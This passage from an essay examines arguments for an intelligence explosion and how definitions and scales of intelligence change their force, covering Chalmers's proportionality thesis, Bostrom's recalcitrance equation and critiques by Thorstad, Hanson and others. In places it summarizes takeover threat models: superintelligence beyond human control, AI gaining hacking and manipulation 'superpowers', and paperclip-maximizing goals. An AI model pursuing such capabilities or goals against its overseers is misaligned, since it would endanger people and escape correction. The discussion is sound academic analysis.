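| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, but other weights greatly change how much more intelligent GPT-5 appears than GPT-4. If only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning count, at 25% each, GPT-5 scores twice as high as GPT-4 (90% against 45%). If only the three kinds of memory count, at a third each, it scores about a third higher (about 27% against 20%). Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them gives both models zero, because neither can store new memories.

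No set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scores at least as high on every ability. But if one model were better at reasoning and the other at memory, even their ranking by intelligence would depend on the weights.

The scale also stops at 100%, which stands for one well-educated adult. The total can therefore show that AI has reached the human level but not how far it has gone beyond it, which matters in the takeoff debate. For example, GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that proved important new theorems could score no higher there.

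AI research is not among the ten abilities, although some of them surely help with it. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test the underlying abilities because systems can pass broader tasks through workarounds. For example, a system that can't store memories could keep a notebook. Testing the underlying abilities makes sense if the aim is to compare machine minds with human ones. But for Good's argument, a system that relies on a notebook is as dangerous as one with a good memory if it designs AI systems equally well.

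### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in which abilities they improve, and whose. The first, as the Effective Altruism Forum defines it in *Speed superintelligence*, can do whatever a typical human mind can do, but much faster. As in the speed explosion, finishing more designs by next year would be enough to start Good's loop. *Superintelligence 5* mentions hardware components ten million times faster than neurons. But to a mind that thought a million times faster than we do, a three-month training run would feel like 250,000 years. It would spend nearly all of its time waiting, so thinking even faster would hardly help it produce the next system sooner.

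*Collective superintelligence* covers systems made of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Good's argument seems to apply here too, since a group that is better at designing machines could design a better group. Yet organisations already outperform individuals, and the description of *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) includes the argument that firms are "superintelligences" that improve only slowly. So being better than any individual at design is not enough to start an explosion. Copying might make the difference. A firm that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find or train one, whereas a group of AI systems only needs more computers. The speed of growth then depends on the supply of computers and on how well the copies work together.

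A quality superintelligence is the closest to what Good described. *Quality superintelligence* defines it as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". But according to *Superintelligence 5*, it need not be better than humans at the things they can already do. It could therefore excel at some form of thought that humans can't do and still be mediocre at designing machines. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine rules this out. Anyone who starts from Bostrom's definition has to add that the new abilities include designing machines or help with designing them.

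Humans could in principle do anything a quality superintelligence can do, because a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand, including the superintelligence's own. The difference in quality is still real in practice, because people have only a lifetime to finish.

### Having abilities and reaching goals

The philosopher Magnus Vinding objects that "intelligence" in takeoff arguments first means mental abilities and later means the ability to achieve goals, which in humans also depends on tools, institutions and the division of labour. Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, grants that differences in IQ have real consequences. But IQ leaves out many cognitive abilities, and cognitive abilities are only one part of what lets people reach their goals.

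Nobody could make a modern computer chip alone, however high their IQ. Chip makers depend on design software, specialised machines, suppliers, and thousands of people who each know a small part of the process. So a machine with better mental abilities than any engineer wouldn't necessarily make better chips than the industry does.

Some definitions make it easy to confuse ability with success. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper that seeks matching definitions for humans and machines, emphasises the maximal capacity to complete novel goals successfully through perceptual-cognitive or computational processes. But having the capacity to complete a goal is different from completing it. A bored child may leave a puzzle unfinished that she could easily solve, and a capable engineer may be unable to produce a design because she has no factory.

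One can reply to Vinding, as to Chollet's similar argument, that an AI system could use everything people have already built. A narrower version of Vinding's objection still applies. Existing tools and institutions can support the first rounds of improvement, but if later rounds need new factories or new kinds of experiment, progress also depends on how fast those can be developed. An argument about mental abilities alone doesn't establish that.

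The economist Robin Hanson questions whether intelligence is a single thing that can be improved. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011, collected in *Our Future*), he imagines someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness", uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised and to improve the theory itself, and after a few rounds conquers the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" refers to many different things that we want, and nobody expects one theory to cover them all. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is nearly as broad. Making something smarter requires improving a wide range of abilities, and he knows of no easy or fast way to do that.

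He makes an exception for someone whom a drug has left barely able to think, because stopping the drug can restore many abilities at once. But no such change would improve a healthy mind so broadly. In an essay from the year before, he compared minds to cities. Cities work well because people have got many details right, so gradual changes usually succeed where a complete redesign would not.

The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 count somewhat against this view, since seven of the ten abilities improved between the two models. Ten of the 30 points gained were for sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and one could count these as the removal of a handicap. The other 20 were spread over five abilities, from mathematics to working memory. General training methods can evidently improve many abilities together without a grand theory of intelligence. But this took about two years and a great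 deal of human work, and Hanson is disputing the idea that one machine could do it alone in days or weeks.

Hanson's opponents also don't need a grand theory, because a machine that can edit copies of its software and test each change could collect thousands of narrow improvements, which is how Hanson says cities improve. No animal or person has been able to copy their brain, change it and compare the two versions, so it proves little that smarter creatures show no clear tendency to raise their own intelligence, an objection made in an Econlib post on Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson is right that many small improvements don't automatically add up to a sudden one. How quickly they add up depends on how many a system can find and how long each takes to test.

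### One word in several premises

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018, makes the charge of equivocation step by step. It finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the whole range of human cognitive abilities, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. According to the essay, Bostrom's argument needs a different one at different steps:

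1. A machine that surpasses humans in intelligence will be better than they are at building AI. This follows if intelligence covers all human cognitive abilities, because building AI is one of them. A high score on a single scale doesn't guarantee it, since a machine could pass IQ tests and be useless at AI research.
2. Its intelligence will then grow exponentially, because the rate of improvement is proportional to its level. Here intelligence has to be a single quantity. A list of separate abilities has no level that could go into the equation.
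3. It will acquire "superpowers" such as hacking, social manipulation and technology research. This again requires the whole range of abilities, because good planning alone doesn't give a machine command of language or science.
4. It may keep an absurd goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The essay finds this plausible for a skilled planner, but not for a machine that can also ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own desires.

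The move from step 1 to step 2 matters most for takeoff. One reader replied that the single quantity is irrelevant, because an AI could improve on several variables at once. The mathematics supports this reply. Suppose that an AI researcher needs two abilities, writing code and judging which experiments are worth running, and that each starts at 1. If each ability grows at a yearly rate equal to the other's current level, both grow exponentially and reach about 20 after three years, even though the equations contain no single quantity called intelligence. If judgment can't improve, coding rises by only 1 a year and reaches 4 after three years.

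A set of abilities can therefore improve explosively, but only if the right abilities reinforce one another and every essential ability improves too. That is a claim about AI research, and it can't be inferred from the meaning of "intelligence". The example also assumes that one can measure each ability in meaningful units, which IQ scores don't provide.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related charge against the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives their version of that argument as follows:

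1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon hold that premise 1 is about general intelligence, a collection of abilities that matches or exceeds the human level in all relevant respects, while premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason about how to achieve whatever goal one has. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful, because a machine that surpasses us in every domain also surpasses us in ethics. It would recognize that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would adopt a better goal.

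Häggström, a mathematician, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence, including ethical reasoning, that doesn't serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maker that considered preserving ecosystems instead would need a standard for comparing the two goals. Since it wouldn't have changed its goal yet, its standard would be the number of paperclips. Preserving ecosystems would normally produce fewer of them, so the machine would keep its old goal even if it understood ethics perfectly well.

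A machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips might still change that goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine starts to care about ecosystems, and offers a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine accepts because doing so results in more paperclips. So intelligent agents can revise their final goals, but Häggström expects them to do so rarely, and for reasons that come from the goals they already have.

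Häggström admits a gap in this reply. A sufficiently intelligent machine would abandon paperclips if there are objective moral truths, if any such machine can discover them, and if knowing them compels it to act on them. Even then, people might not be safe, since it could be morally better to replace them with something happier. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström doubts that all of them hold. He also concedes that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

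*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects the separation of intelligence from values, but for a different reason. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This may well be true of animals. If it also applies to AI, it suggests that training shapes a system's values and abilities together, but not that those values will be good for us.

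Häggström's reply seems to me to repair the logic of the argument, but it makes premise 1 harder to support, which he doesn't discuss. If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes the prediction that machines will be far better than humans at achieving goals. High scores on mental tests are no longer enough to support that prediction, and Vinding's question about tools and institutions applies again.

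### A genius on an island, and a million copies

In Vinding's exchange, the other side pointed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who achieved far more than anyone could have with an average brain. If von Neumann were stranded on an uninhabited island without books or tools, a psychologist would find his mental abilities as high as ever. His universal intelligence wouldn't fall either, because Legg and Hutter's measure covers all environments, not just the island. But he would lose most of his ability to reach his goals there. He would struggle to feed himself, and a fisherman who had grown up on the island would probably do better.

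Suppose he designs a better computer in the sand. Good's argument requires that step, but nobody can build the computer, so it can't design the next one. An AI system is less isolated if its developers give it computers to work with. It can rewrite and test its training software on those machines, but it would still need a factory to make a new kind of chip, so isolation limits software improvements less than hardware ones.

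If a million copies of an average AI researcher ran as software, each would score the same as the original on a test of individual mental abilities. A million people chosen at random would include about 1,350 with an IQ above 145, but a million copies of an average person would include none. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copies together might still achieve far more than the original.

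How much more many copies can do than one depends on the work. A million copies can check a million separate ideas in the time one researcher needs to check one. But if a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, they can finish it at most ten times faster. *Superintelligence 5* adds that communication between the parts creates overhead, and that groups of people often benefit from having different knowledge and approaches. Identical copies would lack that benefit at first, though they could specialise later.

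Past growth in the number of scientists offers some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated from lists of significant advances that output per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose. He blamed the way science is organised, because researchers can't read or absorb most of what others discover. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment had to be far more difficult than the last.

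These estimates are informal, and a count of famous discoveries may miss a good deal of progress. If the explanation is poor communication, AI systems that can share memories might largely avoid the problem. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, the copies will also have only harder ones left to find, and the millionth copy will add much less than the first. Even so, the copies could start Good's loop without being more intelligent than the person they were copied from. They would only have to find one design for a better researcher that this person would not have found in a lifetime.

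## The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Good's argument has no premise about how much better each machine is than its predecessor, or about how long each step takes. Two later arguments partly fill this gap. Chalmers adds a premise about how the ability to design machines grows from one generation to the next, and Bostrom gives an equation for how intelligence grows over time. Both treat intelligence as a quantity, though Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't use the word "intelligence".

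### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
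3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a machine having no motivation to create a successor. A lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater, so if machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, the argument is wrong. Without this restriction, the conclusion would amount to the nearly trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers concedes that the distinction is unclear when resources run short. If a machine can't build its successor for lack of chips, the shortage could be described as keeping it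 from using its ability or as meaning it never had the ability.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he gave the second argument a smaller role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Bostrom. They objected that even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it did, so our own existence is poor evidence that it is easy to produce.

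The extension premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce greater intelligence. Simulating a brain more precisely doesn't raise its intelligence either. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

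For the amplification premise, he calls the first AI+ AI1 and its creator AI0, and writes δ (delta) for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system must be the creation of the one before and exceed it by at least δ. The premise then follows in three steps:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI1.
2. Whenever there is an AIn, there will be an AIn+1, absent defeaters.
3. If the sequence continues, it eventually reaches AI++.

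Step 1 is true by definition. Chalmers establishes step 3 by treating δ as a ratio, such as 1.1, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. The remaining step, step 2, depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

### What the proportionality thesis demands

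Suppose that human designers produce a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. The thesis implies that this system can produce one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and that its successor can do the same. After 49 generations, the system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original human designers. The thesis has to hold at all 49 steps, including the last ones, where the designers are already dozens of times as intelligent as any human.

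Chalmers considers how it might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Each system is still better than the last, but none ever gets more than about 21% above the starting level, much as the series 1, 1.5, 1.75 never reaches 2. Yet gains can shrink without creating a ceiling if they shrink slowly enough, as the last row shows:

| Gain per generation | Level after 1 | After 2 | After 10 | After 100 | Ceiling |
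|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.6 | 13,800 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 1.10 | 1.155 | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.21 |
| 10%, 9.1%, 8.3% and so on | 1.10 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 11 | None |

In the last row every generation adds 0.1, so the percentage gain keeps falling. This breaks the proportionality thesis at every step after the first, but the sequence still reaches 100 times the human level after 990 generations. A critic can therefore refute the thesis by showing that returns diminish, but to show that superintelligence is out of reach, the critic must also show how quickly they diminish.

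In his commentary on Chalmers's paper, the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of exponentially smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, since each system in the sequence must exceed the last by at least δ. In the series 1, 1.5, 1.75, δ is 0.5, so the third system doesn't qualify as AI2 and the sequence stops at AI1. The reply is correct, but McDermott's doubt then applies to step 2, since the definitions don't guarantee that a qualifying successor is possible. Chalmers acknowledged this. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

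His own evidence for the thesis is brief. He says that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, and doesn't show that the thesis keeps holding after many rounds of improvement. He also objects that the example concerns design ability, not intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers. It also isn't obvious that Turing's lead in design ability was small, since the computer itself is a reason to think it was large.

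Chalmers reports a parody that shows how much the thesis assumes. A teacher in one of his audiences imagined a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at all teaching, including teaching teachers. Good's reasoning implies that a teaching explosion should follow. Nobody expects one, partly because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and partly because human brains can only learn so much. Chalmers suggests that designing AI may differ in both respects, but that difference is what the thesis asserts.

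The thesis is also stated in generations rather than years. Forty-nine steps take about half a century at one generation a year, and about four years at one a month. Chalmers expects the steps to be quick because AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. If the generation time stays fixed, gains of 10% produce ordinary exponential growth. Ord shows that singular growth requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

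If the thesis fails, Chalmers can fall back on speed and numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. But he has stipulated that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, so by falling back he would give up the claim that intelligence will explode, though he would keep many of the practical consequences.

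### An explosion without "intelligence"

Chalmers restates the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, or that it can be compared between humans and machines. This version uses two capacities, G and H. G helps a system create systems with more G. H is a capacity that we care about and that rises with G. Chalmers argues that if G explodes, H does too.

The formal version starts by giving every system a positive number for G, with higher numbers for greater capacity. It then needs three definitions:

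- G′(x) is the highest level of G that system x is able to create in another system.
- G is self-amplifying relative to us if G′(us) is greater than G(us), and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G among the systems that descend from us through ever higher levels of G. That is, if G(a) is greater than G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) is at least G(a)/G(b).
- G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, there is a level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H.

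Let G be programming skill and H be scientific ability, which is close to an example Chalmers uses. Suppose the best human programmers score 100 and can write a system that scores 120. Its score is 1.2 times theirs, so by the second definition the best system it can write scores at least 1.2 times 120, or 144. That system can write one that scores at least 172.8. After 26 generations, programming skill is more than 100 times the human level.

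How fast scientific ability grows depends on how closely it follows programming skill. Suppose that scientific ability gains one point each time programming skill grows tenfold. This satisfies the third definition, because a high enough programming score guarantees any scientific score, however high. But a tenfold gain in programming takes about 13 generations, so science gains only one point in that time, even though programming grows exponentially. Few people would call that an explosion in scientific ability. Chalmers concludes only that H will eventually pass every level, absent defeaters.

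If scientific ability depends on slow experiments, it might level off however well the systems program. Then G wouldn't even loosely track H, and an explosion in programming ability wouldn't produce one in scientific ability. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He thinks a link is more plausible for science than for happiness, since a better programmer isn't necessarily happier. But a better programmer might be better at creating happy systems, and he allows H to rise in such side branches rather than in the programmers themselves.

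He also relaxes the other conditions. The links have to hold only for some type of system that we can build, and only for enough generations to produce the explosion. If a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G, 38 generations are enough when G grows by 20% in each.

This version answers people who reject the idea of general intelligence. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis's critical review of Bostrom's book, finds this version more plausible than Bostrom's. But it still requires measurement, because the second definition compares ratios of programming skill, and a ranking of programmers doesn't provide those. Chalmers concedes that a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, could make the original argument fail. G also has to cover every skill that limits the design of new systems, which for AI research includes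 judging experiments as well as writing code.

Chalmers sums up the requirements as self-amplification, correlation and manifestation. Manifestation means that systems actually use their capacities. He thinks this requirement is the most likely to fail, because humans or their machines might decide not to build the next system.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the sequence of generations with continuous growth. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the chapter on the speed of takeoff, gives his equation in words:

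Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, not Yudkowsky's measure of how improbably good an outcome is. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. In symbols, dI/dt = O/R.

At first, human developers supply the effort. As the system becomes more capable, it contributes to its own improvement, so O rises with I. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes O as αI + β, where αI is the system's contribution and β is everyone else's. With constant recalcitrance k, the equation becomes dI/dt = (αI + β)/k. Once I is large, β hardly matters and the rate is proportional to I, so growth is exponential. The doubling time is about 0.69 × k/α, which could be a week or a century depending on the values of k and α. Thorstad points out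 that under many assumptions the growth would be modest.

In Bostrom's second case recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, with R = 1/I. If human effort stays constant, dI/dt is again proportional to I. Bostrom assumes that capacity doubles every 18 months at this stage, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Then the system's own effort starts to count. Measure effort so that the developers supply 1 unit, and start the clock when the system supplies 1 unit as well. The equation becomes

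dI/dt = 0.0385 × (1 + I) × I

with time in months. The factor 1 + I is the combined effort, and the last I comes from dividing by 1/I. The constant is the one that makes I double every 18 months when only the developers work on it.

| Level relative to the start | Developers alone | Developers and system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 7.5 months |
| 10 times | 60 months | 15.5 months |
| 100 times | 120 months | 17.7 months |
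| 1,000 times | 179 months | just under 18 months |
| Infinite | Never | 18 months |

These figures match those Thorstad reports from Bostrom's model. Once the system does nearly all the work, the equation is close to dI/dt = k × I^2, which is singular growth with p = 2.

Bostrom's equation can give linear, exponential or singular growth in intelligence, depending on how recalcitrance changes. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works out both of Bostrom's cases and adds a third, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. In that case, if the system does all the work of improving itself, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel, and intelligence grows linearly.

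### The units of intelligence

Benthall complains that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. This matters for the sum 1 + I, which adds a system's intelligence to its developers' effort and so requires the two to share a unit. Hoffman makes the assumption of a shared unit explicit by treating intelligence as a type of optimization power.

IQ points don't work as a measure of *I*, because they don't count units of anything. Bostrom says, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that if we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. The sum makes sense if *I* is the number of human researchers the system can replace, but then the equation describes research labour, and a million copies of one researcher would have a million times the *I* of the original.

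*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls Bostrom's treatment of intelligence the biggest problem in his argument. MIRI answers that he never meant the equations as measurements. Bostrom calls them "intended for illustration only", says one could represent intelligence by many abilities instead of one number, and notes that physical limits would end the growth before it became infinite. His main point is that progress speeds up more when AI systems do most of the work.

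MIRI adds the analogy of an imaginary Sumerian merchant who notices, 5,000 years ago, that writing preserves good ideas and that good ideas lead to better ones. He predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. He has no unit for knowledge, and we would now distinguish several kinds of it, but his prediction is still better than assuming that nothing will change.

That is a fair defence of the general idea that feedback speeds up progress, but not of the merchant's choice between exponential and singular growth, or of any particular date. To predict either, he would need to measure how much each new idea helps with the next, just as Bostrom needs to measure recalcitrance.

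### Whether recalcitrance would be low

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad grants three of them some plausibility. If the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, there may be quick ways to simplify it. A system could also absorb a huge body of text, such as the Library of Congress, and developers could run it on more or better hardware. Thorstad objects that each of these is an ordinary improvement that may soon run out, while an explosion needs low recalcitrance for a long time. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that general reasoning ability might pass a threshold and allow rapid self-improvement. Thorstad thinks these last two suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

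As an example of falling recalcitrance, Bostrom points to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. If constant effort had produced these doublings, recalcitrance would have fallen as 1/I. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, since doubling the number took 18 times as much research by 2014 as it did in 1971. He concludes that hardware's recalcitrance rose. According to Hoffman, Bostrom himself mentions the extra resources.

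Whether this correction defeats Bostrom's argument depends on what *I* measures. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. If *I* is that number, a year of research added about 3 million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the effort. The effort per transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000, so recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed. If *I* instead rises by one point per doubling, the effort per point rose 18-fold, and Thorstad is right.

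Thorstad's other objection to the Moore's law example is therefore stronger. A chip with 1,000 times as many transistors is not 1,000 times as intelligent in any obvious sense, and it certainly doesn't do 1,000 times as much design work. But Bostrom gets singular growth only if the quantity whose recalcitrance falls also supplies the effort to increase it.

### Benthall's definition of intelligence as prediction

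Benthall instead assumes that getting more intelligent involves getting better at prediction, and asks how much a machine could improve its predictions by modifying itself. He argues that if improving prediction is hard enough, there can be no intelligence explosion, whatever else intelligence includes.

He first shows how rising recalcitrance can limit growth in Bostrom's equation. If effort is 2I + 1 and recalcitrance is I + 1, the rate of growth is 1.5 when I is 1, 1.9 when I is 9, and 1.99 when I is 99. The rate approaches 2, so growth becomes nearly linear even though the system puts ever more effort into improving itself.

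His model of prediction is Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose that a disease affects 1 person in 100, and that a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. For someone with a positive result, the rule gives a probability of 1 in 12. Benthall distinguishes four ways in which a machine could predict better:

- Accuracy. It could follow the rule more exactly, but nothing beats following it perfectly. In the example, a perfect calculation gives 1 in 12.
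- Speed. It could reach the 1 in 12 sooner, up to the limit of its hardware.
- The prior, or what it believed before the evidence. Benthall holds that a machine can't improve this intelligently on its own, because any good reason to change it would itself be evidence.
- Data. A second, independent positive test raises the probability to 45%. But the machine has to get the test from the outside world.

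Accuracy and speed have limits, so their recalcitrance becomes infinite as the machine approaches them. The recalcitrance of the prior is infinite from the start. Benthall says the recalcitrance of data is unknown because it depends on the machine's surroundings. He concludes that a machine mainly needs faster hardware and better data to improve its predictions, and that growth won't be explosive if these become harder to get.

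This is a useful result about a machine that only rewrites its own software, but it doesn't show how far today's systems are from the limits. A program that approximates Bayes' rule poorly could improve a great deal before it reached them. The result also doesn't show that data will be scarce, since an AI system with a laboratory or internet access can collect more. Benthall says that his argument is not decisive, though he also describes the barriers to algorithmic improvement as prohibitively high. A reader in the online discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* thought that the paper overreached, but agreed that one can't treat recalcitrance as constant. He said that mould in a refrigerator and a nuclear explosion both look exponential at first and then level off, and that they differ in scale.

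### Thorstad's general objections

Besides criticizing Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments, Thorstad argues that the claim of an intelligence explosion starts out improbable and needs strong evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. How improbable the claim is depends on which quantity is supposed to grow. Computers have become more than a thousand times as fast within living memory, so predicting another such gain in speed is a much smaller claim than predicting one in general intelligence. Chalmers also claims less than Bostrom, because he allows decades for the last step.

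Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that returns fall because of the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with machines won't stop the decline.

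This objection requires only a count of what research produces, not a definition of intelligence. It is a serious reason to doubt that the proportionality thesis holds for 49 generations. But if better AI means more or better AI researchers, each discovery also increases the effort that goes into the next one, whereas the number of human researchers rises slowly. Ord shows that growth can then be singular even though ideas keep getting harder to find, provided the added effort outweighs the added difficulty. Thorstad grants that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing research productivity, so the dispute is about how strong each effect is.

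His next reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of an algorithm's work can't run faster, the whole algorithm can speed up at most tenfold, the same limit as for a project shared by a million copies. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and one slow stage can hold up the rest. This objection also applies whatever intelligence is. MIRI concedes a similar point about very fast minds, that if a discovery requires a particle accelerator, building it may take longer than the thinking. The best reply is that a better designer can sometimes avoid the slow step, for example by finding an algorithm that doesn't need it. The tenfold limit holds for a fixed method, so the objection is strongest where the slow step is physical and has no substitute.

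Physical limits are harder to avoid. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if they use too much power, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars. Nobody in this debate denies that such limits exist, and Chalmers and Bostrom both mention them. The disagreement is about how far away they are. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Bostrom argues that a speed at least a million times that of the human brain is physically possible, partly because light travels more than a million times as fast as signals between neurons. The limits therefore leave plenty of room for greater speed. How much room they leave for greater intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. Legg and Hutter's score, for example, can't exceed 1 on any hardware.

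Thorstad's last objection depends most on how intelligence is defined. He argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He finds a 33-millionfold gain in intelligence implausible, but that figure is the growth in the number of transistors in the best chips between 1972 and 2022. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power led to only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. If intelligence grows as performance did in these fields, exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

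The figures are real, but each score has its own scale. In chess and Go, each equal gain in rating multiplies the expected odds of winning by the same factor, so linear growth in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad anticipates this kind of reply and asks anyone who prefers another measure of intelligence to propose one and explain why gains on it should bring proportionate gains in the ability to design AI. That demand is reasonable, but it also applies to his own examples, because a program can improve steadily at chess, on any scale, without getting any better at designing its successor.

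## How the choice of scale changes the shape of growth

Suppose that a laboratory builds four AI systems, one a year, and that three teams score them. The teams agree on the ranking but use different numbers:

| System | A | B = log2 of A | C = A/(1 + A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |

Growth is exponential on A and linear on B, which counts how often A has doubled. On C it levels off, because C can never reach 1. If the teams know only how the systems rank, they have an ordinal scale in Stevens's sense, and all three columns are equally correct.

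### The proportionality thesis on different scales

Suppose also that each system designs the next. Each can then build a system with twice its own A, so doubling the designer's A doubles the A of the system it builds, as Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires. On B, each step adds 1, so the gains as B goes from 1 to 4 are 100%, 50% and 33%. A designer at 2 has twice the B of a designer at 1, but the system it builds has only 1.5 times the B (3 instead of 2). The same machines therefore satisfy the thesis on A but not on B.

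The scale also determines how far away superintelligence is. Suppose humans are level with system 2, and superintelligence is 100 times the human level, the figure Chalmers uses. The designers pass that level after 7 generations on A. They need 99 generations on B, by which time the value on A is about 10^30. They can never reach it on C, because 100 times the human value of 0.67 is 67, and the scale ends at 1.

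In his reply to commentators, Chalmers rewords the thesis so that an increase of δ in a designer's intelligence yields an increase of δ in what it can design. If δ is a difference and not a ratio, this version holds on B, where a designer one point better builds a system one point better. It still fails on C, where raising the designer from 0.50 to 0.67 raises its product only from 0.67 to 0.80.

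To deal with rescaling, Chalmers restricted his argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. But intuition is better for ranking machines than for judging how far apart they are. Few people have a firm view on whether the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

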